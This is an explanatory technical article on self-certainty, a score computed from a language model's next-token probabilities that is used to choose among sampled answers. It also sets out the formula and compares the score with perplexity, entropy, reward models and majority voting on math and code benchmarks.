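# Self-certainty: judging a language model's answer from its own output probabilities

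## Choosing among sampled answers: the background

A language model often gives different answers to the same question on different tries, some right and some wrong. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) proposed choosing among these answers using self-certainty, a score computed from the probabilities the model assigned while writing each one. They hypothesized that a model is more likely to be right when its probabilities are concentrated on a few options at each point in the text, and the score measures how far those probabilities are from an even spread.

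### How a model writes a response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. Given the question and the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_j$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

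$T$ is the temperature, which we take to be 1 for now. The resulting probabilities, one for every token, are the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. One complete response, including any written reasoning, is called a trace.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so sampling picks a token other than the most likely one more than a third of the time.

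Two settings change those odds. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At $T = 0.6$ the four probabilities become 81%, 12%, 7% and 0.2%, and at $T = 2$ they flatten to 45%, 25%, 21% and 8%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the rest to zero and rescales. The set grows when the distribution is flat and shrinks when it is peaked, as *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains. In the toy case, a top-p of 0.9 keeps three tokens at $T = 1$ but only two at $T = 0.6$, if the software applies temperature first.

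Kang and colleagues sampled with those values, temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9. The leading token in the toy example would now be drawn 87% of the time. But responses are long, and one with twenty such positions would follow the leading token at all twenty only about 6% of the time.

### One question, three answers

GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, includes a question about a man buying 16 glasses. One glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of the price. The correct answer is $64, since each pair costs $8 and he buys eight pairs. Kang and colleagues show six responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Two give 64. Three give 50 because they count the first glass at $5 and each of the other fifteen at $3. The other gives 12.50.

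In the last trace, the model correctly prices the second glass at $3 but then prices the third at 60% of $3. It computes every later token from text that contains this mistake. It recognizes a geometric series, applies the right formula and correctly sums a series that doesn't match the question. The question and the model were the same in all six cases, but the draws differed.

A correct answer is therefore among the samples, but a random pick would find it only one time in three. Best-of-N, the general method for improving on a random pick, samples N responses, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. It does not specify how to compute the score.

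### Reward models

One option is to train a second model as a grader. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. Researchers now call this kind of grader an outcome reward model. The team sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a model to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions to each problem, ranked them with this model and returned the top one. On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with such a grader slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

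With the 6-billion-parameter grader, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the grader scores highly. Any method that keeps only the highest-scoring solution has this risk, however the scores are computed.

An outcome reward model also learns from solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, because they are labeled "correct". A process reward model scores each step instead. To train one, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions. The model outputs a probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so a single doubtful step lowers it. On recent AP science and AMC math exams, with 100 samples per question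 from a generator built on GPT-4, the solution with the highest process score was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when choosing by outcome score and 61.3% by majority vote.

Human labels on that scale are expensive, and reward models trained on automatic labels can fail to beat a majority vote. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had models finish each partial solution eight times and labeled its last step by how many of those attempts reached the right answer. They did this for about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions each. On eight samples per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the best of the first reward models trained this way averaged 65.5% over seven benchmarks, while a majority vote averaged 66.2%. Stricter filtering of the labels improved later versions.

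A reward model needs labeled training data, memory for a second model, and a pass of that model over every response. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes reward models that write their verdicts as text, so scoring 64 responses requires generating 64 more texts. In one version, the text also includes reasoning before each step's judgment. The advantage of a reward model is that it returns a number for each response, even if there is only one.

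### Self-consistency and universal self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, did without the second model. Their method, self-consistency, samples several traces, extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each and returns the most common one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

The vote counts each response's final answer and ignores its reasoning. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with a single response to 74.4% with a vote over 40 responses.

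Voting relies on correct traces converging on one answer, however differently they get there, while wrong traces scatter across many. The right answer can then win without more than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. Voting still recovers the correct answer if the other 70% is spread thinly over many wrong ones. Voting fails on the glasses question because three traces made the same mistake, so 50 wins. Taking more samples might not help, because if 50 is this model's most probable answer, a larger vote will only make 50 more likely to win.

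Self-consistency needs answers that a program can extract and match, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Two working programs with different code would get one vote each, and so would two good summaries. The method returns an answer and its share of the vote. Wang and colleagues found that this share closely tracks accuracy on GSM8K, so a split vote is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. Self-consistency cannot rank two traces that reach the same answer.

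Counting matching answers fails on summaries and open-ended questions, which have no single string to match. For such tasks, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the sampled responses into one prompt and asked the model to pick the most consistent one by number. On math problems, where counting does work, this method was nearly as accurate with eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, scoring 90.2% against 90.4% on GSM8K and 37.4% against 37.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

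The method requires an extra call to the model, with a context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) large enough for all N responses. Even well before the window was full, going from 8 samples to 16 lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues attributed the drop to the model's difficulty reading long contexts and its imperfect counting. Kang and colleagues left out the MATH result for 64 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because more than a fifth of the data overflowed the window. The method also returns only its chosen response, without a score or a ranking of the others.

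### What self-certainty saves

A model computes a next-token distribution at each step as it generates a response. Self-certainty is an average over those distributions, so scoring a response needs no further generation and, as Kang and colleagues point out, almost no extra computation. It also requires no trained reward model, second prompt, or matching answers. However, someone who has only the finished text and no access to the model can't compute it, because the text doesn't include the distributions.

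Choosing among 64 responses by self-certainty still requires generating all 64, as voting does, and generating them takes most of the computation. At the same N, self-certainty therefore uses no less computation than self-consistency. It avoids the one long call that universal self-consistency needs. Compared with a reward model that reads each response in a single pass, it mostly saves the work of training and running a second model.

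Unlike self-consistency, which takes a vote among sampled answers, self-certainty can score a single response. A vote with only one sample is always unanimous, so it gives no information about that response.

### Baselines

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position. It produces only one response, so it is the natural baseline for methods that choose among several.

Kang and colleagues add a second baseline, FirstAns, which takes the first extractable answer among the N samples. Its score can differ considerably from that of greedy decoding. On LiveBench-Math, a benchmark released after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that model scored 12.23% with greedy decoding and 17.66% with FirstAns on eight samples. On GSM8K, greedy decoding scored higher, with 84.00% against 82.08% for FirstAns. Much of the LiveBench-Math gap presumably comes from responses that ignored the required format,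 since FirstAns can skip to another sample and greedy decoding cannot. A selection method could therefore beat greedy decoding there without choosing well among answers, so FirstAns is the fairer comparison.

The oracle, at the other end, finds a correct sample whenever one exists. It can't be deployed because it needs the answer key, but its accuracy is the upper limit for any selection method. (Cobbe and colleagues write it as test@N, Zhang and colleagues as pass@N.) For eight samples from PaLM 2-L on MATH, Chen and colleagues report 57.2% for the oracle and 37.9% for self-consistency. So on roughly one problem in five, the model produced a correct answer but the vote discarded it. This gap somewhat overstates the room for improvement, because the oracle also gives credit for lucky guesses.

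### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score should have two separate properties. It should be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the responses given a probability of 0.8 are correct, and it should rank correct responses above incorrect ones.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or vice versa. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and assigns 0.6 to every response. That score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among responses. If a score ranks responses perfectly, halving every value preserves the ranking but destroys any calibration it had. Wang and colleagues conflate the two properties in a footnote. They found that PaLM-540B gave its different traces very similar probabilities, after adjusting for length, and concluded that the model was poorly calibrated and so could not separate right from wrong. Their evidence is relevant to ranking, but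 calibration would need a separate test.

Self-certainty ranks responses but doesn't give the probability that any of them is correct. For example, the six responses to the glasses question scored between 15.87 and 17.13, and these scores can't be read as chances of being right.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct response outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the glasses example, the two correct responses scored 16.94 and 16.36. The three that answered 50 scored 16.21, 16.13 and 15.87, and the one that answered 12.50 scored 17.13. The correct response scores higher in six of the eight possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, so the AUROC is 0.75.

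Best-of-N would still return 12.50, because it uses only the top of the ranking. Kang and colleagues chose this example to show such a failure, so it doesn't indicate how often such failures happen, but it does show that a score with a decent AUROC can still pick a wrong answer. AUROC also depends on which pairs of responses are compared. All six responses here answer the same question. If the pairs come from many questions, a score can have a high AUROC just because it is higher on easy questions, which doesn't help in choosing among several answers to one question.

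## How self-certainty is calculated, and how it differs from other confidence scores

Self-certainty is the average distance between a response's next-token distributions and the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Kang and colleagues treat the uniform distribution as the point of maximum uncertainty.

### The formula

Take a response of $n$ tokens from a model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability the model assigned to vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$. Then

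$$\text{Self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[-\frac{1}{V}\sum_j\log(V p_{ij})\right]$$

where log is the natural logarithm.

A uniform distribution would give each token a probability of $1/V$, so $V p_{ij}$ is the model's probability for a token divided by the uniform one. Its logarithm is positive when the model's probability is above $1/V$ and negative when it is below. The formula's inner sum, divided by $V$, averages this logarithm over the vocabulary. When a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, almost all the others fall far below $1/V$, so the average is strongly negative and the minus sign turns it into a high score. The outer sum, divided by $n$, averages over positions.

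At a single position, the score is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution $q$ differs from another, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = \sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Setting every $q_j$ to $1/V$ gives the inner part of the self-certainty formula. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Self-certainty is therefore lowest, at zero, when the model gives every token the same probability at every position. It has no upper limit.

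Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and its responses to the glasses question scored about 16 or 17. By the formula, a score of 17 means that the geometric mean of all the probabilities is $e^{-17}/V$, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. That number describes the typical token in the vocabulary, which would nearly always make no sense at that point in the text. The most probable token contributes only one term in 128,000.

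### The same score from logits

Self-certainty has a simpler form in terms of logits. At temperature 1, the softmax gives

$$\log p_j = z_j - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The last term, called the log-sum-exp of the logits, is the same for every token. Substituting this expression into the score for one position gives

$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j}\left(\log V + z_j - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}\right) = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j z_j - \log V$$

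So self-certainty at one position is the log-sum-exp of the logits, minus their mean, minus $\log V$.

The toy vocabulary from the previous section has logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their log-sum-exp is 2.95 and their mean is 0.96. Subtracting the mean and $\log 4$, which is 1.39, from the log-sum-exp gives a score of 0.60, the same result as working from the four probabilities.

If one token has nearly all the probability, the log-sum-exp is almost equal to that token's logit, so self-certainty is roughly the top logit minus the vocabulary's average logit, less a constant. This approximation holds at most positions in a confident response.

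Kang and colleagues also work out how the score responds to each logit, as a step in their argument about why training tends to raise self-certainty. The derivative of the score with respect to the logit of token $k$ is $p_k - 1/V$. For a token with a probability of 0.6, a small rise in the logit raises the score by about 0.6 times as much. For a token with almost no probability, the same rise lowers the score by about $1/V$ times as much, which is negligible. But with 128,000 such tokens, lowering all their logits by one unit raises the score by almost 1, even if the chance of drawing any of them was already close to zero.

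The logit form also saves memory and avoids a rounding problem. Storing every next-token distribution for a 1,000-token response takes 128 million numbers, or about 256 megabytes at two bytes each, and 64 such responses take about 16 gigabytes. A program can instead compute the log-sum-exp and the mean while the logits are still in memory, and keep one number per position. The rounding problem arises with probabilities because the smallest positive number in the common half-precision format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A probability of 10⁻¹³ therefore rounds to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

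### Constants and signs

Kang and colleagues give a second version, the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the model's, which leaves out the $V$ inside the logarithm:

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log p_{ij}$$

Since $\log(V p) = \log V + \log p$, this version is exactly $\log V$ higher. That difference is constant for a given model, so both versions choose the same response. It is about 11.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a raw score is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

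Two later papers print a reversed sign, which matters more. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, write self-certainty as the average of $\log p$ with no minus sign, although they select the response with the highest score. Taken literally, this would select the least certain response. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, write the KL divergence at one position as $\log V + \frac{1}{V}\sum_j \log p_j$, the negative of the correct expression. For the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, this gives −2.08, but a KL divergence can't be negative.

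Both papers describe the score in words as Kang and colleagues define it, so the differences in their formulas are probably typesetting errors, not different methods. But code that copies either formula will rank the responses in reverse order.

### The other confidence scores

Many other scores can be computed from next-token distributions, and they differ mainly in which tokens they count and how much weight they give each one.

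The simplest is the average log-probability. At each position, it takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that the software drew, and it averages these over the response. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i)\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the token drawn at position $i$. A response with a higher average log-probability always has a lower perplexity, so ranking responses by either score selects the same one. Jin and colleagues call the average log-probability "trajectory-level entropy", which is easy to confuse with entropy itself.

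Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy $H$ of the model's next-token distribution is low when the distribution is peaked, so researchers use $-H$ as a confidence score. Average log-probability is closely related to entropy. If the software samples at temperature 1 without top-p, the expected log-probability of the token it draws is exactly $-H$, so the average log-probability over a long response is a noisy estimate of the average negative entropy.

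The Gini score is the sum of the squared probabilities. It equals the chance that two independent draws from the same distribution produce the same token. The name comes from Gini impurity, which is used in decision trees and equals one minus this sum.

Distributional perplexity is the exponential of the entropy, again with a minus sign to make it a confidence score. At a single position, it always ranks two distributions in the same order as entropy. Over a whole response, the order may differ, because taking the exponential before averaging gives extra weight to uncertain positions. Suppose response X has two positions with entropies of 0 and 2, while response Y has an entropy of 1.1 at both. X is more certain by average entropy (1.0 against 1.1), but Y is more certain by average distributional perplexity (3.0 against 4.2).

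Several scores use only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Maximum probability is the probability of the most likely token, or its logarithm. Probability disparity, one of the scores Jin and colleagues compare, is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens.

Top-K confidence is closer to self-certainty. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, average the negative log-probabilities of the $K$ most probable tokens at each position. They also use the name "self-certainty" for the average of this score over a response. This average is the same as the cross-entropy version of self-certainty only if $K$ covers the whole vocabulary, and in practice $K$ is about 20. The choice of $K$ matters because with $K = 1$, the score would be the negative log-probability of the most probable token, which *falls* as the model becomes more certain. A larger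 $K$ works as a confidence score because it includes tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set $K$ to 20 and use the full-softmax probabilities without rescaling the top 20 to sum to one. They also introduce the logit gap, the difference between the logits of the most likely token and a lower-ranked token, the 20th in their main comparison. Log-probabilities give the same gap as logits because the log-sum-exp cancels.

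In the table below, $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest probability at a position. Each score is written so that a higher value means more certainty, and the score for a response is the average over its positions.

| Score | Value at one position | Tokens that count |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $-\frac{1}{V}\sum_j \log(V p_j)$ | All, with equal weight |
| Average log-probability | $\log p(y_i)$ | The token drawn |
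| Negative entropy | $\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ | All, weighted by probability |
| Gini | $\sum_j p_j^2$ | All, weighted by probability |
| Distributional perplexity | $-\exp(H)$ | All, weighted by probability |
| Maximum probability | $p_{(1)}$ or $\log p_{(1)}$ | The most likely |
| Probability disparity | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | The two most likely |
| Top-K confidence | $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_{(k)}$ | The $K$ most likely, with equal weight |
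| Logit gap | $\log p_{(1)} - \log p_{(20)}$ | The most likely and the 20th |

Self-certainty at a position equals the average logit gap between the top token and every token in the vocabulary, minus both $\log p_{(1)}$ and $\log V$. The logit gap in the table is just one of the gaps in that average.

### Which scores depend on the token drawn

Average log-probability and perplexity depend on the sampled token, while the other scores depend only on the probability distribution, as Jin and colleagues point out for self-certainty, entropy and probability disparity.

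Suppose a model gives "add" a probability of 90% and "subtract" a probability of 0.1%, and it samples "subtract". The log-probability at that position is −6.9, whereas "add" would have given −0.1. Self-certainty at that position is the same whichever token the model samples. An unlikely token can affect self-certainty only at later positions, because the model computes their distributions from text that includes that token.

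Kang and colleagues think this later effect exposes mistakes, and they illustrate it with a quadratic equation. The model has correctly reached $x^2 - 12x + 16 = 0$. One continuation wrongly factors the left side as $(x-4)(x-4)$, and the other applies the quadratic formula to get $6 \pm 2\sqrt{5}$. Self-certainty averages 14.49 over the wrong continuation and 17.02 over the correct one. Negative perplexity gives the wrong one a slightly better score, −1.18 against −1.21. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that an early error lowers the model's confidence in the steps after it, even when those steps follow correctly from the error.

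That is a single example, and the glasses question is evidence for the opposite. Of its six traces, the one that mistook the prices for a geometric series near the start had the highest self-certainty.

In the quadratic example, both continuations begin from the same text, so the model should have had the same distribution for the first token of each. Yet Kang and colleagues report first-token scores of 14.85 and 17.53. They probably score the distribution that comes after each token, instead of the one that token was drawn from. Their formula supports this reading because it conditions on every token up to and including position $i$, although elsewhere they list the distributions as starting before the first token. Shifting the scores by one position hardly changes the average over a response of several hundred tokens, but it matters to anyone looking at the scores of individual tokens.

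### Why self-certainty and entropy can disagree

Self-certainty and entropy are both calculated from the whole distribution and meant to measure how peaked it is, but they can rank two distributions in opposite order. The table shows three distributions over a vocabulary of four tokens.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.0299, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 0.6, 0.3999, 0.00005, 0.00005 |
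| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 4.45 | 3.92 |
| Entropy (lower is more certain) | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Gini | 0.941 | 0.942 | 0.520 |
| Maximum probability | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Top-K confidence, $K = 2$ | 2.32 | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| Top-K confidence, $K = 3$ | 3.08 | 4.48 | 3.78 |

A is far more certain than C by entropy, and most people would probably agree. A model with distribution A produces the same token 97 times out of 100, while a model with distribution C chooses almost evenly between two tokens. Self-certainty is nevertheless higher for C, entirely because of the two tokens that would almost never appear. For A, the four values of $\log(4p)$ are 1.36, −3.22, −3.22 and −3.22, which average −2.08. For C, they are 0.88, 0.47, −8.52 and −8.52, which average −3.92.

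Distribution B has the same leading probability as A and the same two tiny probabilities as C, so comparing it with each separates the effect of the leading probability from the effect of the tiny ones. A and B differ only in how the last 3% is divided among the other three tokens, but B's self-certainty is more than double A's. From B to C, the leading token's probability falls from 97% to 60%, and self-certainty drops by only 0.53.

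The entropy formula multiplies each token's logarithm by its probability, so a token with probability 0.00005 adds only about 0.0005. Self-certainty weights every token's logarithm equally, so very unlikely tokens, whose logarithms are large negative numbers, affect it much more than they affect entropy.

Another way to see this is that KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Self-certainty is $\mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p)$, where $U$ is the uniform distribution. The opposite order gives

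$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel U) = \log V - H$$

which is just negative entropy plus a constant. So "distance from uniform" doesn't by itself settle which score to use. Entropy measures that distance too, in the other direction, where it can never exceed $\log V$. In the direction of self-certainty there is no such ceiling, because a single token can raise the score without limit as its probability approaches zero.

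With a real vocabulary the imbalance is much greater. If a model with 128,000 tokens goes from a 60/40 split between two tokens to a 97/3 split, while the tiny probabilities of the other tokens stay the same, self-certainty rises by about 0.00002, whereas the six responses to the glasses question differed by as much as 1.26. How evenly the model is split between two tokens therefore barely changes self-certainty unless the probabilities of the other tokens change as well.

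It may well move, since the same computation produces all the logits, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The case for counting the whole vocabulary therefore has to be empirical. Kang and colleagues found that, with large numbers of samples on LiveBench-Math, choosing answers by self-certainty worked better than choosing them by entropy, Gini or distributional perplexity.

The last two rows of the table show that top-K confidence can rank distributions differently depending on $K$. With $K = 2$, A is the most certain distribution and C the least, but with $K = 3$ the order from most to least certain is B, C, A, the same as for full self-certainty. A $K$ of 20 leaves out more than 99.9% of a real vocabulary, so a result for top-K confidence may not hold for self-certainty.

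### Replacing the uniform reference

Self-certainty weights tokens equally because its reference distribution is uniform. Kang and colleagues tested one alternative, based on how often a model actually uses each token. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer every question in the MATH training set eight times and counted how often each token appeared. They then replaced the uniform distribution with these frequencies and used the resulting KL divergence to choose among responses.

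This changes which tokens matter. If the reference replaces the uniform distribution in the formula, a token that made up 3% of the text gets a weight of 0.03, and tokens that never appeared, which are most of the vocabulary, get no weight. The 20 most frequent tokens included a space, "the", several digits, and fragments of mathematical notation such as "frac".

| Reference | MATH, $N = 8$ | MATH, $N = 64$ | GSM8K, $N = 8$ | GSM8K, $N = 64$ |
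|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 54.60% | 56.46% | 87.19% | 88.55% |
| Measured frequencies | 54.70% | 56.78% | 85.97% | 86.35% |

Accuracy barely changed on MATH, but on GSM8K with 64 samples it fell by 2.2 points, or about 29 of the 1,319 test questions. Kang and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the two datasets, which is plausible because frequencies from MATH's competition problems give weight to notation that rarely appears in GSM8K's word problems. They could have tested this explanation with frequencies measured on GSM8K, but they report only those from MATH. They recommend keeping the uniform reference, which also needs no data.

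The more surprising result is that removing the weight of tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens didn't hurt accuracy on MATH, though this was a single trial with one model. If those tokens carried information that common tokens lacked, accuracy should have fallen there as well.

### Temperature, top-p and vocabulary size

Tiny probabilities dominate the average, so self-certainty is sensitive to anything that alters them. Top-p sampling is the extreme case because it sets most probabilities to zero. In the toy vocabulary, a top-p of 0.9 removes the fourth token. The logarithm of its probability becomes minus infinity, which makes the score infinite. With a real vocabulary, almost every response would score infinity, so the scores couldn't be used to rank them. A program must therefore compute self-certainty before it applies top-p. Entropy doesn't have this problem, because by convention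 a token with zero probability adds zero.

Kang and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9 and report finite scores, so they presumably used the distributions from before truncation. They don't say whether they calculated the scores before or after applying the temperature of 0.6, and the choice makes a large difference. The toy distribution scores 0.60 at temperature 1, 1.38 at temperature 0.6, and 0.17 at temperature 2.

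This follows from the logit form. When one token dominates, the score depends mainly on the distance between the top logit and the mean, and temperature divides that distance. For a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct response that scores 17 at temperature 1, the distance is about 29. With the same model and text at temperature 0.6, the distance is about 48 and the score is about 36.

Every response to a question goes through the same change, so the ranking stays mostly the same. Some responses may still switch places, because the rule is only approximate at positions where several tokens have substantial probability. Temperature divides the logit gap exactly, so a ranking by logit gap never changes.

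Vocabulary size affects the score too. Adding four tokens with a probability of one in a million each to distribution A raises its self-certainty from 2.08 to 6.56, even though the model's behavior barely changes. Real vocabularies differ in size and in how many tokens are irrelevant to a given text, such as words from other languages or reserved slots that the developers never used.

Raw scores from different models are therefore not comparable. Jin and colleagues report an average of 23.8 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, early in training on programming problems. That is well above the 16 or 17 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the glasses question, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is surer of its answers. The vocabularies, the tasks and possibly the temperatures differ, and leaving out the $\log V$ term would be enough to explain the gap. These differences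 disappear in best-of-N, which compares several answers from one model to the same question.

### Getting the probabilities

Calculating full self-certainty requires all the logits at every position, or at least their log-sum-exp and mean. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get these values, even without recording them during generation, because the model can process a finished response in a single pass and produce the distribution for every position.

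One model can also score text that another model wrote. Kim and Kim used Qwen2.5-0.5B to score traces from much larger 8-billion-parameter models. The score then measures the small model's certainty about the larger model's text.

Companies that sell access to their models over the internet may return much less. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, users can request the 20 most likely tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities, but the system sometimes returns fewer. Support for this varies by model.

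The probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens aren't enough to calculate self-certainty. They give the total probability left for the rest of the vocabulary, but not how it is divided. If the top 20 hold 99.9%, self-certainty is lowest when the other tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. That minimum is about 6.9, but the true value could be 7, 17 or 30, depending on how unequal the shares are.

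Top-K confidence needs only those 20 log-probabilities. Fu and colleagues computed it with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, on their own server. For each position, vLLM lists the token it drew and then the most likely candidates. Their code discards the entry for the drawn token and averages the rest, so drawing an unlikely token doesn't directly affect the score.

Some of OpenAI's recent models don't return even 20 log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they never return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for GPT-6 Astra, which also doesn't accept a custom temperature or top-p.

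A request can fail even when the documentation says it is supported. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several earlier models and found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of the drawn token. But requests for two or more candidates per position caused server errors on all of them except GPT-5.1. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned 20 candidates, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The drawn token's log-probability is enough to calculate perplexity, but not top-K confidence.

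Developers who use GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol can't compute any of the scores in this section from the model's own probabilities, but they can still take a majority vote.

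## Picking the single most self-certain answer

The simplest way to use self-certainty is to sample several traces, score each one and return the trace with the highest score. In published tests, this usually gives more correct answers than sampling a single trace, but fewer than a majority vote over the same traces.

### The main experiment

Kang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9. From these they formed pools of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses, and they used every confidence score to choose from the same pools. They dropped responses with no extractable answer and averaged the results over five repetitions.

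Dropping responses without an answer helps perplexity more than self-certainty. These responses often come from the model repeating itself or stopping early. On level 4 of MATH, whose difficulty levels run from 1 to 5, perplexity tended to favor them, while self-certainty tended to rank them low. Perplexity would probably do worse than it does here on tasks where a program can't recognize a missing answer.

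### Comparing the confidence scores

Kang and colleagues first compared self-certainty with entropy, Gini, distributional perplexity and ordinary perplexity on LiveBench-Math. With eight samples, self-certainty was barely ahead of ordinary perplexity, at 20.87% accuracy against 20.44%. From 16 samples on, the other four scores, which all use the whole distribution, did better than ordinary perplexity. Only self-certainty kept improving at 32 and 64 samples, while the others leveled off or fell. With 32 samples, self-certainty reached 22.01% and ordinary perplexity dropped to 18.32%. Taking the first extractable answer gave 17.66%.

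Choosing by perplexity also gave worse results with more samples on MATH, but slightly better results on GSM8K and on CRUXEval-O, a benchmark that asks for the output of a Python program. Self-certainty beat perplexity on all four datasets at both sample sizes, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. Kang and colleagues explain the decline with more samples by citing an earlier finding that text quality improves as perplexity falls, up to a point, and then deteriorates sharply. A larger pool is more likely to contain a response with perplexity below that point, and choosing the lowest perplexity will select it.

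The full five-way comparison covers only one model and one benchmark. Kang and colleagues chose self-certainty as their main score partly because of this comparison, so LiveBench-Math is not an independent test of that choice. Zhou and colleagues provide some outside support. In their tests of five newer models, a top-20 version of self-certainty was better on average than negative entropy at ranking answers to the same question.

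### Self-certainty against a vote

The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percent. Some cells are empty because Kang and colleagues ran the reward models on only two of the datasets and left out universal self-consistency results where too many prompts overflowed the context window.

| Dataset and pool size | First answer | Perplexity | Universal self-consistency | Self-certainty | Self-consistency | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
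|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math, N = 8 | 17.66 | 20.44 | 21.08 | 20.87 | 22.50 | – | – |
| LiveBench-Math, N = 32 | 17.66 | 18.32 | – | 22.01 | 26.25 | – | – |
| GSM8K, N = 8 | 82.08 | 87.01 | 87.32 | 87.32 | 89.42 | 88.57 | 93.48 |
| GSM8K, N = 64 | 82.08 | 87.81 | 85.65 | 88.90 | 90.99 | 89.91 | 95.15 |
| MATH, N = 8 | 49.08 | 53.34 | 54.66 | 54.63 | 58.60 | – | – |
| MATH, N = 64 | 49.09 | 51.96 | – | 56.70 | 63.40 | – | – |
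| CRUXEval-O, N = 8 | 42.93 | 44.67 | 43.78 | 45.38 | 47.58 | 42.00 | 47.53 |
| CRUXEval-O, N = 64 | 42.93 | 45.10 | 41.25 | 45.83 | 50.42 | 39.62 | 48.61 |

On MATH with 64 samples, choosing the most self-certain answer gained 7.6 points over taking the first answer. That is more than twice the gain from choosing by perplexity, but only a little over half the gain from voting.

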